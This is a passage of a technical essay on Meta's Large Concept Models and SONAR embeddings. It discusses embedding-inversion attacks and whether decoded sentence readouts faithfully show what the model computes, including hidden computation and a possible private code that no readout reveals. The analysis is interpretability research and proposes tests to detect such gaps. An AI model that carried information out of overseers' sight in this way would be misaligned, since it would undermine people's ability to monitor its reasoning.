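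| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrases of those instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

GTR-base's figures are far below the 92% in the original study, but the search was much smaller and the training passages ran to 128 tokens, several times the length of the test texts. The experiment therefore can't show how much information the vectors contain. It also had no baseline without an embedding, so some of the success on health questions may come from guessing stock openings like "What are the symptoms of".

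The results for paraphrases are the most relevant to SONAR. The paraphrases had the same intended meaning as the general instructions, but their recovery rates were lower with all three encoders. In one printed example, the source was "What strategies should I use to manage a distributed engineering team?", and the reconstruction from the OpenAI vector was "What are the best practices for managing a remote team?", which omits that the team consists of engineers. The network may have been biased toward common phrasing, but Elaasar and Lopes caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

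They also report BERTScores above 87 out of 100 for all the prose, but they did not count how often the recovered text kept names and numbers. In another printed example, a question about the early warning signs of diabetes in adults became one about its symptoms and treatment.

### Inversion without a trained inverter

Training vec2text for a new encoder takes a lot of data and computation, so other researchers have looked for methods that need less of both. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model to propose text one token at a time, embeds some of the candidates with the target encoder, and continues from the most promising ones. It also embeds candidates with a local encoder and learns a linear map from that encoder's space to the target's, which it refines during the search, to limit queries to the target encoder.

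The score that ranks the candidates is

$$S=Z(\text{language-model score})+c\cdot Z(\text{cosine with target})$$

where $Z$ puts both quantities on a common scale and $c$ grows as the map becomes more accurate. The first term favors likely text and the second favors text that matches the vector.

On web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 17.14 on BLEU-2, which counts matching words and word pairs, while vec2text scored 2.83. The comparison puts vec2text at a disadvantage because it had only 1,000 training examples instead of millions. Zero2Text's reconstructions had an average cosine of only 0.70 with their targets, from which a user could at least tell that most of them were far from the source.

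*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) instead works from the vector alone, without re-embedding its guesses. This avoids repeated queries to the encoder but also loses the numerical check they provide. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), an overview of such methods, reports that all the attacks it covers need either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. Access to SONAR's encoder is easy to get because Meta has published it.

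### What carries over to SONAR

Two findings should apply to SONAR. The first is that a decoder's initial output can contain much less information than the vector holds. SONAR's own results already suggested this, because changing only the decoder improved reconstruction, and the effect is much larger in vec2text.

The second is that re-embedding a text measures how well it fits its vector, and a search can use this measure to find a better text. SONAR's standard decoding doesn't use it. According to *SPARTA* (2025), which uses SONAR to generate paraphrases, the default is a beam search of size 5. This search keeps the five partial sentences that the decoder rates most probable, and never checks how close the finished sentence's embedding is to the original vector. The most probable sentence may therefore not be the closest one.

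The improvement would probably be smaller for SONAR, because its first decoding is already much closer to the source text. Google trained GTR-base for search and gave it no decoder, so vec2text had to be trained afterwards to recover text from the vectors, and its first guesses were poor. SONAR's encoder and decoder were trained together, and a single pass with the base decoder scores close to 80 BLEU in English.

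SONAR's training may also have removed some of the information about wording that vec2text uses. If two sentences differ only in using "cautioned" or "warned" and their vectors are almost identical, a search on a real sentence's vector could still find the right one, because only the true sentence matches perfectly. The difference would be far too small to trust in a predicted vector.

### A predicted vector has no source text

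When vec2text inverts an embedding computed from a text, cosine similarity can indicate whether it has recovered that text. The source text's embedding has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target, and Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts share an embedding in practice. If a candidate's similarity is lower, the search should continue.

One example is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass, who was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The second guess had a cosine of 0.99 with the target but gave his birth date as 18 August and his birthplace as "Egeland". The third corrected both but still scored 0.99 because it lacked a comma, and the fourth reached 1.00.

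An LCM may predict a vector that no sentence's embedding matches with a cosine of 1.00. If the best match a search finds has a cosine of 0.95, the search may have missed a better sentence, or there may be none, and the score doesn't show which. A reader also can't tell whether the match is like the second guess about Nabo Gass, which had two wrong facts, or the third, which had none.

The closest sentence can also have a meaning that neither of the model's alternatives has. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* averaged the SONAR vectors of two restaurant reviews, one calling the food terrible and the service slow, the other calling the food excellent and the service prompt. The midpoint decoded to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow." If an LCM's prediction were split between the two reviews, its readout might be this mixed one, even if there was no particular reason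 to predict it. Inverting the midpoint more accurately wouldn't help, because there is no original review to recover.

Vectors that lie between those of real items can still be meaningful. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) trained a language model to describe vectors that represent films, then had it describe points halfway between *Forrest Gump* and other films. No film exists at these points, but the descriptions remained largely consistent with the vectors. Consistency tended to fall for points further from the two films, and as the researchers moved vectors further along a chosen direction. This is probably the closest published parallel to reading a predicted sentence vector, though it measured whether descriptions matched the vectors, not whether a system's next step had one definite meaning.

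### Small distances and large errors

Even when a matching sentence exists, a small distance doesn't guarantee the right facts. In a SONAR example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, adding "not" to a long sentence saying that research grant funding may be available produced a vector with a cosine of 0.98 to the original. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave only 0.96, so the sentence with the opposite meaning scored as the closer match.

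If we scale the vectors to length 1, a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.2, so an error would have to shift the prediction by 0.1 along the line between the two sentences to make the wrong one closer. A random error of the size considered earlier would shift it by only about 0.01 along that line, so random errors would rarely confuse the two. But an LCM's errors are unlikely to point in random directions. A model that is unsure whether funding will be available would tend to err along the line between the two sentences.

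Numbers seem even more fragile. The same paper reports ten decodings, each with slight noise added, of a sentence that put the cost of a regulation at \$29 million, with a range of \$7.7 to \$87 million. All ten kept the \$29 million, but none kept the range. Some gave \$77 to \$87 million, others \$7.7 to \$8.7 million, and one gave \$7,700 to \$8,700. The paper doesn't include a decoding without noise, so SONAR may have lost the range even then. Either way, a single decoding would not have shown that the ten fluent sentences agreed on the cost but not on the range.

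### A correction loop for LCM readouts

A researcher could adapt vec2text's search to an LCM, but no one seems to have published a test of this. The closest work is the anomaly detector by Allesiardo and colleagues, which checks whether repeated encoding and decoding gives consistent results but wasn't built for an LCM's predictions.

The simplest version would produce a set $C$ of candidate sentences from the predicted vector $\hat{x}$, re-encode each one and keep the nearest:

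$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\in C}\lVert\text{encode}(w)-\hat{x}\rVert$$

The candidates could come from both of Meta's English decoders, with some random sampling for variety. The set should also include versions of the leading candidates with a changed number, an added or removed "not", or a stronger or weaker hedge, since the decoder may never propose these itself. The result would be the nearest sentence together with its remaining distance, which is the own round-trip error for that sentence, and the closest rivals. Here is an invented result:

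| Candidate | Distance from the predicted vector |
|---|---|
| The council voted to repair the piers. | 0.31 |
| The council voted not to repair the piers. | 0.32 |
| The council voted to repair two piers. | 0.33 |
| The inspectors will return in June. | 0.58 |

The prediction is evidently about a council vote on the piers. Reporting that the council voted for the repairs would be a mistake, because the opposite sentence fits almost as well. If real sentences of this length typically decode to text within 0.1 of their own vectors, a distance of 0.31 also suggests that no candidate fits well. The projection test for single claims could then show whether the vector leans towards either outcome.

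Vec2text's results suggest that this version may not help much. Morris and colleagues also tried generating many first guesses and choosing the closest, without correcting any. BLEU rose only from 31.9 to 34.5 with beam search, and fell to 25.3 with random sampling. Almost all of vec2text's gain came from a network that had learned to use the difference between the guess's embedding and the target. Choosing among SONAR's candidates may work better because they start closer to the target, but the loop would probably be more useful for identifying doubtful readouts than for repairing them.

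The next step would be to train a corrector. It would be safer to train it on the vectors of real sentences with added errors, so that the right answer is always the sentence that the vector came from. If it were trained instead on an LCM's predicted vectors, with the true next sentences as the answers, it would learn to fix the LCM's mistakes. For example, if the LCM wrongly predicted that the council would demolish the bridge, the corrector might write "repair" because that is what usually follows in such documents, and the reader would never learn of the mistake.

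The same kind of data could test the simple version. The researcher would disturb the vectors of real sentences by amounts similar to an LCM's errors, run the loop, and count how often it preserves numbers, negations and hedges compared with ordinary decoding. Some of the disturbances should move the vector towards that of a sentence making the opposite claim, since random noise alone would make the task too easy. If the loop doesn't help when the source is known, there is little reason to use it on predictions.

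The remaining distance would be less informative for SONAR-LLM, which Dragunov and colleagues trained through the frozen decoder, than for Meta's LCMs, whose training targets were the vectors of real sentences. SONAR-LLM was trained to produce vectors that make the decoder write the right words, regardless of which vectors those words would produce when encoded again. A SONAR-LLM vector could therefore be far from the vector of its own readout and still decode to exactly the sentence that the model learned to express.

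## Whether the model goes on to use what the text says

Even the sentence that best fits a predicted vector describes only that vector. Whether it also helps explain the later sentences depends on what the LCM receives as input when it predicts them.

### Two ways to continue a document

Suppose an LCM has processed three sentences about the bridge and predicted $\hat{x}_4$, which decodes to "The council voted to repair the piers." A system could predict the fifth sentence in two ways:

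$$\text{Direct feedback:}\quad \hat{x}_5=f(x_1,x_2,x_3,\hat{x}_4)$$

$$\text{Re-encoding:}\quad \hat{x}_5=f(x_1,x_2,x_3,\text{encode}(\text{decode}(\hat{x}_4)))$$

With direct feedback, the model receives all 1,024 numbers as it predicted them and doesn't use the decoded text. With re-encoding, the encoder receives only the words, so the fourth sentence can affect the fifth only through its text. Two predicted vectors that decode to the same sentence would then have the same effect on the rest of the document.

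Re-encoding would prevent later sentences from depending on anything the decoder had left out. It wouldn't guarantee causal faithfulness, because the model could still ignore part of the decoded sentence, such as the reason for the repairs.

### Which one the LCM uses

Meta's paper suggests that the LCM feeds each predicted embedding directly back in as input, without first decoding it to text. The stopping rules compare vectors, and Barrault and colleagues say that SentenceVAE, unlike their own design, has to decode and re-encode. They also write that the LCM doesn't generate output in any particular language, which would be an odd description if it had to write each sentence in a language such as English before predicting the next.

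The released code fits this reading. *run inference*, a script that someone outside Meta posted on Hugging Face, calls Meta's generator for the Two-Tower model. The script gives the generator a trained model, some settings, the vectors of the prompt sentences and the vector for "End of text." The generator returns up to 24 new sentences as vectors, and the script calls the SONAR decoder only after that. The script shows the generator's inputs and outputs but not the loop inside it, so the generator could in principle load a decoder of its own. Together, the script and the paper's description make that unlikely.

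Using a new decoder changes the readouts without changing the run. Janeiro and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder of their newer SONAR with the encoder frozen, partly with LCM-style models in mind. If someone decodes one LCM run with both of Meta's English decoders, the two texts may give different numbers, even though the model made only one series of predictions.

The stopping rules depend on the vectors, not the decoded text. In the example about research grants, adding "not" to a long sentence left a cosine of 0.98 between the two versions, well above the 0.9 at which generation ends. An LCM that predicted such a sentence and then its negation would stop there, and someone reading the two sentences would see no reason for it.

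### An invented calculation over three sentences

This invented example treats each vector as a single number to keep the arithmetic simple. A document states that a bridge can carry 95 tonnes and that two identical lorries are waiting to cross. It gives two conflicting weights for each lorry, 47 and 49 tonnes. The model averages the two figures, counting the first at 60% and the second at 40%, so its vector for the next sentence is 47.8.

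The decoder writes the nearer of the two figures, "47". (It could write "48" only if SONAR placed the sentence with "48" between the other two, and we assume it doesn't.) The model then doubles the weight and compares the result with the limit.

| Sentence | Direct feedback: vector | Direct feedback: readout | Re-encoding: vector | Re-encoding: readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | One lorry weighs 47 tonnes. | 47.8, passed on as 47 | One lorry weighs 47 tonnes. |
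| 2 | 95.6 | Together they weigh 94 tonnes. | 94 | Together they weigh 94 tonnes. |
| 3 | 95.6 is above 95 | The bridge cannot carry both. | 94 is below 95 | The bridge can carry both. |

In the second sentence the decoder chooses between 94 and 98, the doubles of the two original figures, and 95.6 is nearer to 94.

In the direct-feedback version, every step follows correctly from 47.8 and the mistake is in the printout, but a reader would probably conclude that the model can't compare 94 with 95. If the limit were 90 tonnes, both methods would give the same three sentences, so the reader would notice nothing wrong and believe that the model had arrived at 47.

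A real LCM may not behave like this. Every input in training was the vector of a real sentence, so the model was never trained to interpret a point between two sentences. It also wasn't trained to carry uncertainty from one sentence to the next. But nothing in the direct loop moves the vector back to "47". The first layers rescale the vector and multiply it by a matrix, so an input between two sentences first becomes an internal state between the states those sentences would produce. Finding out what the later layers do with that state would take an experiment.

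The same problem could arise in Quant-LCM, whose sums of codebook entries can also fall between sentences.

### What re-encoding would cost

A researcher could make an LCM continue from re-encoded text by having it generate one sentence vector at a time, decoding that vector, encoding the text and adding the result to the context. The decoded text would then contain everything the model carried forward from that step, though some detail would be lost each time.

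In the lorry example, rounding 47.8 to 47 removed the model's uncertainty about the weight, so the model no longer reached the safer conclusion. SONAR's ordinary paraphrasing would cause another kind of loss. If the decoder turned "cautioned" into "warned", the model would continue from "warned".

Such changes could accumulate into paraphrase drift. Each sentence goes through SONAR only once, because its new vector then stays in the context, but a fact goes through again whenever the model restates it in a later sentence. If a detail survives each pass with probability $p$, and the passes are independent, it survives $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. If $p$ were 0.98, a value chosen only for illustration, a detail would have an 82% chance of surviving 10 restatements and a 67% chance of surviving 20.

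Real drift might be slower than the formula suggests, for two reasons. The original sentence remains in the context, so the model can go back to it instead of copying the latest restatement. And after one pass through SONAR, a sentence already has the wording the decoder tends to produce, so a second pass may change less. For example, "chairman" will probably stay "chairman". But drift could also be worse, since one wrong number may lead to several false conclusions.

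Meta's published figures cover only single passes. One pass didn't increase Two-Tower's average distance to the true next sentence, so re-encoding may not make its predictions worse overall, though numbers and negations can change without showing up in that average. To measure drift, a researcher could encode and decode the same thousand real sentences 20 times and count how many numbers, negations and hedges are still intact after each pass.

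Re-encoding might even improve the writing, because it would give the model the vectors of real sentences, like those it trained on. Base-LCM should improve the most if its average-like predictions partly explain why its stories are so incoherent. Rerunning Meta's story test with re-encoding would show whether this happens, and how much coherence the better models lose with the more transparent method.

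Re-encoding would take longer, however, because the decoder has to finish writing each sentence before the LCM can start on the next. With direct feedback, the decoder can process all the sentences of a finished document at once. The encoding itself adds little time, since Barrault and colleagues report that one GPU encodes 300 to 400 sentences per second.

### Computation that no readout shows

Re-encoding would make the text the only link between sentences, but it would reveal nothing about the work inside each step. In the 7B model, the contextualizer has 5 layers and the denoiser has 14. For each new sentence, the contextualizer runs once and the denoiser runs 40 times, which makes

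$$5+14\times 40=565$$

passes through a layer before there is anything to decode. Guidance almost doubles this, because it needs a second prediction at every step.

A token-based model can do as much computation per sentence as an LCM. The 1.4B Llama that Meta trained for comparison has 24 layers, so an average sentence of 27 tokens takes 648 layer passes. The 1.6B Two-Tower LCM, with 13 denoiser layers, takes 525 by the same count. But Llama outputs a token after every 24 passes, and that token constrains what it can write next, while the LCM outputs nothing readable until the whole sentence is finished. The LCM could add the weights of two lorries during its 525 passes and output only "The bridge cannot carry both", and the sum would then never appear in any readout.

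The partly denoised vectors offer a limited view of this process. At each of the 40 steps, the denoiser estimates the finished vector, and the SONAR decoder could turn every estimate into text. Here is an invented series:

| Denoising step | Decoded estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | The council discussed the bridge. |
| 15 | The council voted on the bridge. |
| 25 | The council voted to demolish the bridge. |
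| 40 | The council voted to repair the bridge. |

This would suggest that demolition was a serious alternative, even though it doesn't appear in the final readout. A researcher could also run many such series from different starting noise to find out when the model usually settles on an outcome. If it settles on "repair" by step 5 regardless of the noise, the context probably determines the outcome.

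The series wouldn't show why the model moved from one outcome to the other. All 40 texts are drafts of the same sentence, but a reader could easily mistake them for steps in an argument that led to the second outcome. Random noise alone might have caused the change.

The early drafts would also be the least reliable. They should be close to averages of the plausible next sentences, so they would probably fit their context as badly as Base-LCM's readouts do. "Demolish" at step 25 might come from the decoder rather than the LCM. Meta's noise-trained decoder may work better on these drafts, but it might also hide the differences that such a study would look for.

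While generating a sentence, the denoiser attends to the context and to the vector it is working on, but not to the partly denoised vectors of other sentences. Only the finished vector enters the context, so none of the intermediate computation passes directly to the next sentence. This makes an LCM convenient to experiment on, because an experimenter can control everything the step contributes to the rest of the document by replacing that vector and recomputing whatever depends on it.

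### Plans the model writes for itself

The planning experiment, which added a one-sentence plan at each paragraph break, comes closest to giving an LCM a readable intention. Barrault and colleagues call this variant the Large Planning Concept Model (LPCM). They envisage a separate planning model whose plans might be as long as a paragraph, but so far they have tested a simpler version with a single One-Tower model. It predicts three kinds of vector: ordinary vectors that stand for sentences, a "break concept" that marks the end of a paragraph, and a "plan concept" that follows the break and describes what should come next.

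To prepare the training data, Meta divided documents into about 320 million paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences each and had Llama-3.1-8B describe the topic of each paragraph. Meta instructed it to write at most one sentence, use as few words as possible and avoid being generic. In the prompt's sample passage, a villain called Voltar wrecks a neighborhood, kills many civilians and challenges Superman to find him. The prompt gives "An old enemy of Superman's, Voltar, appeared and challenged him." as a good description and "Superman" alone as a bad one.

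Plans of this kind name a topic and leave out most of the reasoning. A plan such as "The council decides the future of the bridge" wouldn't show which option the model favored, or why. The paper is also unclear about which paragraph a plan describes. It calls the plan a summary of what should come next, but it also reports that Llama described "each preceding segmented paragraph". If that means the paragraph before the break, the plans in the training data were summaries of text the model had already seen.

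If the plans do describe the coming paragraph, using them would have reduced the training loss, because the real plans used in training contained information about the next few sentences that the earlier text lacked. A plan the model generates itself contains no outside information, but it can still commit the model to one of several possible topics. Its influence would probably be greatest on the first sentence of the paragraph, since after that the model can infer the topic from what it has just written.

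The coherence scores are weaker evidence. The LPCM scored 2.82 and a baseline trained on the same data without plans scored 2.74, with published margins of 0.62 and 0.70. If these margins are standard deviations across texts, the gain is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, though it was significant at the 99.9% level in a paired test.

The gain may not come from the content of the plans, either. The LPCM also learned to mark paragraph breaks, which the baseline never saw, and that alone might have improved the structure of its texts. The extra vector could also help by giving the model another round of computation. Llama-3.1-8B both wrote the training plans and judged the results, so it may have favored texts organized the way it would describe them. Its agreement with human judges was moderate, at 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Meta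 removed the plans and breaks before scoring, so the judge could not reward a text just for containing a plan.

Replacing the model's plan with a different one would test this more directly. Suppose the plan decodes to "The council repairs the bridge," and we swap its vector for the one for "The council demolishes the bridge" before the model writes the next paragraph. That paragraph should be about demolition if the plan guides the writing, but still about repairs if the gain came from the breaks or the extra computation. A second comparison model, trained with breaks but no plans, would show how much the plans add to coherence.

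Even if the paragraph followed the swapped plan, a decoded plan could still leave out part of what the vector encodes. The original vector might have encoded demolition as a possibility, and the paragraph might have reflected that doubt even though the decoded plan mentioned only repairs.

### Replacing a vector and comparing what follows

The same kind of experiment would work for any sentence. A researcher would let the LCM predict a vector, replace it, keep the other inputs the same and compare the continuations. *run inference* suggests this would take little programming, because the generator accepts any list of vectors as its prompt. The researcher could request one sentence, edit its vector, add it to the prompt and call the generator again.

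The comparison also has to account for the diffusion model's starting noise. The script uses a setting that adds no further noise during denoising, so the same input and starting noise should always give the same result. Two runs with the same starting noise would then differ only because of the replacement. One pair isn't enough, though, since even a tiny change in the input might lead the model to produce a different plausible sentence. Running each version with, say, 50 different samples of starting noise would be better.

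If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the next predicted vectors before and after the replacement, a suitable measure of the overall change is

$$D=\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\lVert Y_1-Y_2\rVert-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\lVert Y'_1-Y'_2\rVert$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are independent runs of the original version, and $Y'_1$ and $Y'_2$ of the altered one. The last two terms subtract the variation that noise causes anyway. If runs of the same version are typically 0.50 apart and runs of different versions 0.60 apart, $D$ is 0.10. It is zero only when the replacement makes no difference to the distribution. $D$ measures the size of a change but not its meaning, so someone would also have to count which claims in the later text changed.

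The first replacement is the round trip. Let $r$ be the vector of the re-encoded readout, so that

$$\hat{x}=r+\delta$$

where $\delta$ is whatever the round trip removed. Replacing $\hat{x}$ with $r$ tests whether $\delta$ matters. In the lorry example, it would turn "cannot carry both" into "can carry both".

A change in the later text wouldn't prove that $\delta$ held hidden content, because vectors that match no sentence might disrupt the model's output regardless of content. Adding the $\delta$ from an unrelated document to $r$ would help distinguish these explanations. If that disturbs the continuation just as much, the model is probably sensitive to any displacement. If only the original $\delta$ makes the model treat the lorries as heavier than 47 tonnes, that $\delta$ carried information about their weight.

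The second replacement is a paraphrase. The researcher would rewrite the readout, encode the new version and compare its effect with the effect of $r$ rather than $\hat{x}$, so that the loss of $\delta$ doesn't affect the comparison. SONAR could supply the paraphrases. *SPARTA* already uses SONAR's encoder and decoder to generate sentences meant to have the same meaning, although a person or another model should check that they do. A translation would be a stricter test, since it changes every word.

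Meta's multilingual summaries provide some indirect evidence on whether the model uses what the text says. Meta trained the LCM only on vectors of English text, but it often wrote reasonable summaries when given vectors of news articles in other languages. Over the six languages that both models officially support, including English, it scored 20.2 on ROUGE-L, against 19.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also scored above 20 in Burmese, Hausa and Welsh. The model must therefore rely largely on features that SONAR vectors share across languages, and not on English wording. But the articles differ between languages, so the scores don't show whether translating one sentence would leave the rest of a document unchanged. The test also changed the model's input, not a vector that the model had predicted.

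The third replacement changes one fact that has consequences for later sentences, for example from "voted to repair the piers" to "voted to demolish the piers". If the model uses the changed fact, later sentences should mention demolition crews instead of builders and scaffolding, while the day of the meeting should stay the same. If an earlier sentence also mentions the repairs, the researcher has to change that one too, or the model may rely on the unchanged sentence.

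To keep any hidden content in place, the researcher can also add the difference between the two encoded sentences to the original prediction. The replacement is $\hat{x}+(r'-r)$, where $r'$ is the vector of the edited readout.

The possible explanations predict different results, shown in this table. The first results column compares the re-encoded readout with the original prediction, and the other two compare each replacement with the re-encoded readout.

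| What later sentences depend on | Re-encoded readout | Paraphrase | One fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated meaning | Little change | Little change | Related claims follow the new fact |
| Exact wording | Little change | Noticeable change | Changes that don't follow the new fact |
| Content missing from the readout | Consistent change | Little change | Little change |
| Only the other sentences | Little change | Little change | Little change |

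A model that ignores a sentence altogether would pass the first two tests perfectly, so stable results there are evidence of causal faithfulness only if changing a fact also has the right effect. In a real model, later sentences will probably depend partly on the stated meaning and partly on what the readout omits. The model might also use the council's decision and ignore its reason, so testing one claim provides little evidence about others in the same sentence.

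*Large Concept Models* includes none of these tests, although one of its claims depends on the result of the third. Barrault and colleagues list easier "local interactive edits by a user" among the advantages of their design. If a user changed "repair" to "demolish" and the model kept writing about repairs, the edit would be of little use.

The main practical obstacle is obtaining a trained model. The README in Barrault and colleagues' code release has instructions for training the 1.6B versions of Base-LCM and Two-Tower, but no trained LCM to download. Meta trained each of its 1.6B models on 32 A100 GPUs for 250,000 steps. The Hugging Face script loads a Two-Tower model saved at step 250,000, so someone outside Meta has apparently completed a run of that length. The README doesn't mention the LPCM, and anyone testing its plans would have to rebuild it from the paper's description and prompts.

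## Evidence from other models whose internal vectors are decoded into text

Meta offers no trained LCM for download, so the nearest evidence comes from related models that also decode internal vectors into sentences. Several of them use SONAR's decoder. In one experiment, researchers at Meta ran an LCM on vectors computed from video.

### Training a vector by the words it produces

SONAR-LLM predicts the next sentence as one SONAR vector in a single pass, as Base-LCM does, but it learns from a different loss. Dragunov and colleagues run the predicted vector $\hat{x}$ through the frozen SONAR decoder and penalize the model when the decoder gives a low probability to the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of the real next sentence:

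$$L=-\sum_i \log P(w_i\mid w_{<i},\hat{x})$$

The decoder's weights never change. Training uses them only to compute which way to move the vector to make the right words more probable.

The loss doesn't include the vector that SONAR's encoder would give the real sentence. Suppose that sentence is "The inspectors cautioned the council." Its encoded vector might give this wording a probability of only 0.5, because "warned" is almost as likely, and the loss would be 0.69. If a vector some distance away raises the probability to 0.9, the loss drops to 0.11. Training then favors the more distant vector, even if no sentence encodes to it.

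The loss also affects how the model handles uncertainty. Suppose the committee is equally likely to accept or refuse the proposal. A vector that makes the decoder give each sentence a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69, compared with 2.31 for a vector that gives "accepted" 0.99 and "refused" 0.01. So the loss still encourages the model to predict a vector that favors neither outcome, and the readout still states only one. But the decoder's probability for "refused" should now roughly match the model's own uncertainty. A reader could look it up directly, whereas a diffusion LCM has to be sampled many times. No one seems to have checked how well the probabilities match.

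Dragunov and colleagues compared SONAR-LLM with a regression LCM and a Two-Tower diffusion LCM, both trained with Meta's code, and with an ordinary Llama-style LLM. All four were trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-4o graded 512 continuations from each model. In a separate test, each model wrote the third sentence of a story from the first two. The results below are for the largest size, nominally 900 million parameters.

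| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | ROUGE-L, third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression LCM | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 26.1 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 39.4 |
| Token-based LLM | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 39.4 |

SONAR's frozen decoder can evidently produce fairly coherent stories from predicted vectors, which suggests that the two LCMs' poor text came mostly from their vectors, not from a limit of the decoder. The comparison may understate how well diffusion works, though, because Two-Tower came close to a token-based model in coherence in Meta's own story test, where it had far more training data.

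These scores are evidence about whether the decoder renders predicted vectors correctly, but mainly for SONAR-LLM, because its training makes the vectors and the decoded words agree. Meta trained its Large Concept Model without checking the decoded words. The scores also don't show whether a SONAR-LLM vector holds content that is missing from its decoded text.

SONAR-LLM's predicted vectors sometimes seem to be close to the vectors of encoded sentences. The model stops when a predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the encoded vector of "End of sequence.", or after 32 sentences. The published sample stories end well before 32 sentences, so the model seems to predict that vector very closely. But that sentence ends every training document, so the model may predict the vectors of other sentences less closely.

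Dragunov and colleagues don't state whether SONAR-LLM re-encodes each sentence it writes or feeds its predicted vector directly back in as input. Their estimate of the compute needed to run the model includes SONAR's encoder, which would fit re-encoding, but the encoder also has to process the prompt. They also describe the setup as structurally like Meta's regression LCM, which would fit direct feedback. During training, the model's inputs were always encoded sentences. Without re-encoding, it has to continue from predicted vectors that training never pulled towards encoded sentences, so the mismatch between its inputs in training and in use could be larger than in Meta's LCM.

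The released code should settle this. Dragunov and colleagues have also published trained models, so anyone could run the replacement tests on SONAR-LLM now.

### Numbers and the frozen decoder

Dragunov and colleagues also trained versions with 1.3 billion parameters and a trainable decoder. The loss on held-out text fell by more than 10%, but news summaries did not improve significantly. The trainable decoder did help on a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to find a number in a long text and reproduce it exactly. After fine-tuning on this task, the model succeeded in 41% of cases with the trainable decoder and 21.6% with the frozen one.

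Better guessing can't explain this gain, because the number can't be inferred from the surrounding text. At least 41% of the numbers must have survived SONAR's encoder, which apparently stayed frozen, so the version with the frozen decoder lost many of them after encoding. It's less clear where they were lost. That version's vectors may have held numbers that the decoder failed to output, or training the two parts together may have taught the model to represent numbers in a way that its decoder learned to decode. Training a new decoder on the vectors from the frozen-decoder version would help separate these explanations.

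This result is a reason to be cautious about numbers in an LCM's readouts. The 21.6% came from a model fine-tuned specifically to make SONAR's decoder print the right number, whereas Meta's LCMs had no such training. A trainable decoder would be less independent of the model, and the two might develop a private code, as Dingeto's networks did.

### Details that the decoder supplies

*ParaScopes* shows what SONAR's decoder may produce when a vector encodes a topic but few details. The researchers recorded the outputs of the last 12 of 28 layers in Llama-3.2-3B, an ordinary LLM, at each paragraph break. They trained a linear map to predict the SONAR vector of Llama's next paragraph from these outputs, then decoded the predicted vector into text.

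They compared the decoded text with Llama's actual paragraph using a separate embedding model and GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

| Text compared with the actual paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's text without any context | 0.20 | 4% | not given |
| SONAR readout of the activations | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Llama's second attempt with full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

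Encoding and decoding the actual paragraph with SONAR gave text with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the original, so SONAR itself caused little of the shortfall. Either the linear map lost the details or Llama had not yet determined them.

The readouts look specific, though, even when their details are wrong. In one case, Llama wrote about the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto. The SONAR readout described a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, marking the event's 35th anniversary. The study's other method, in which a copy of Llama continues from the same activations, left blanks for the year, the date and the location. The blanks were more useful to a reader than the wrong city, because they showed which facts were missing.

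The researchers also tried to decode an outline of a whole document from the activations at its start. An outline about the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, was decoded as one about "small-scale dinosaurs". Another repeated "Increased Expenditure" line after line. A reader without the original would easily notice the repetition but would have little reason to question the mention of Cologne.

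This study tests decoding with the same decoder that Meta's LCM uses. The study's linear map is cruder than an LCM, so an LCM's readouts probably contain fewer invented details. The study doesn't establish whether the decoded information affects what Llama writes next.

### Sentences decoded from video

Qiu and colleagues trained a vision encoder to turn eight frames of a video into one vector in SONAR space. They kept SONAR frozen and minimized the squared distance between this vector and the SONAR vector of the video's caption. SONAR's decoder then turns the vector into a caption. On PE-Video, a collection of short videos with human-checked captions, this method scored 39.0 on BLEU with the newer SONAR, compared with 30.0 for the best vision–language model of similar size. SONAR's decoder can therefore write useful sentences from vectors that did not come from a text encoder.

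As with Base-LCM, squared error should favor an average, in this case of the embeddings of the many reasonable captions for a video. The lengths of the vectors fit this explanation, since averaging would shorten them. On PE-Video, the vectors from a vision encoder trained only with squared error have an average length of 1.22, compared with 1.69 for the newer SONAR's embeddings.

The same paper helps settle whether Meta's published distances are plain or squared. The original SONAR's embeddings have an average length of 0.264 on PE-Video. If Base-LCM's 0.177 on ROC-stories were a squared distance, its predictions would typically be about 0.42 from their targets, farther than a vector of zeros, which would be only about 0.26 away. Meta's numbers are therefore probably plain distances, although embeddings of story sentences may differ somewhat in length from those of captions. If they are plain,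 the narrower of the two sets of limits on Base-LCM's own round-trip error applies.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how closely a vector matches the text decoded from it, which Meta didn't report for the LCM. They decoded each video vector into a caption, encoded the caption again and compared the result with the original vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.689, slightly higher than the 0.666 for the human captions. They conclude that decoding causes negligible drift in meaning.

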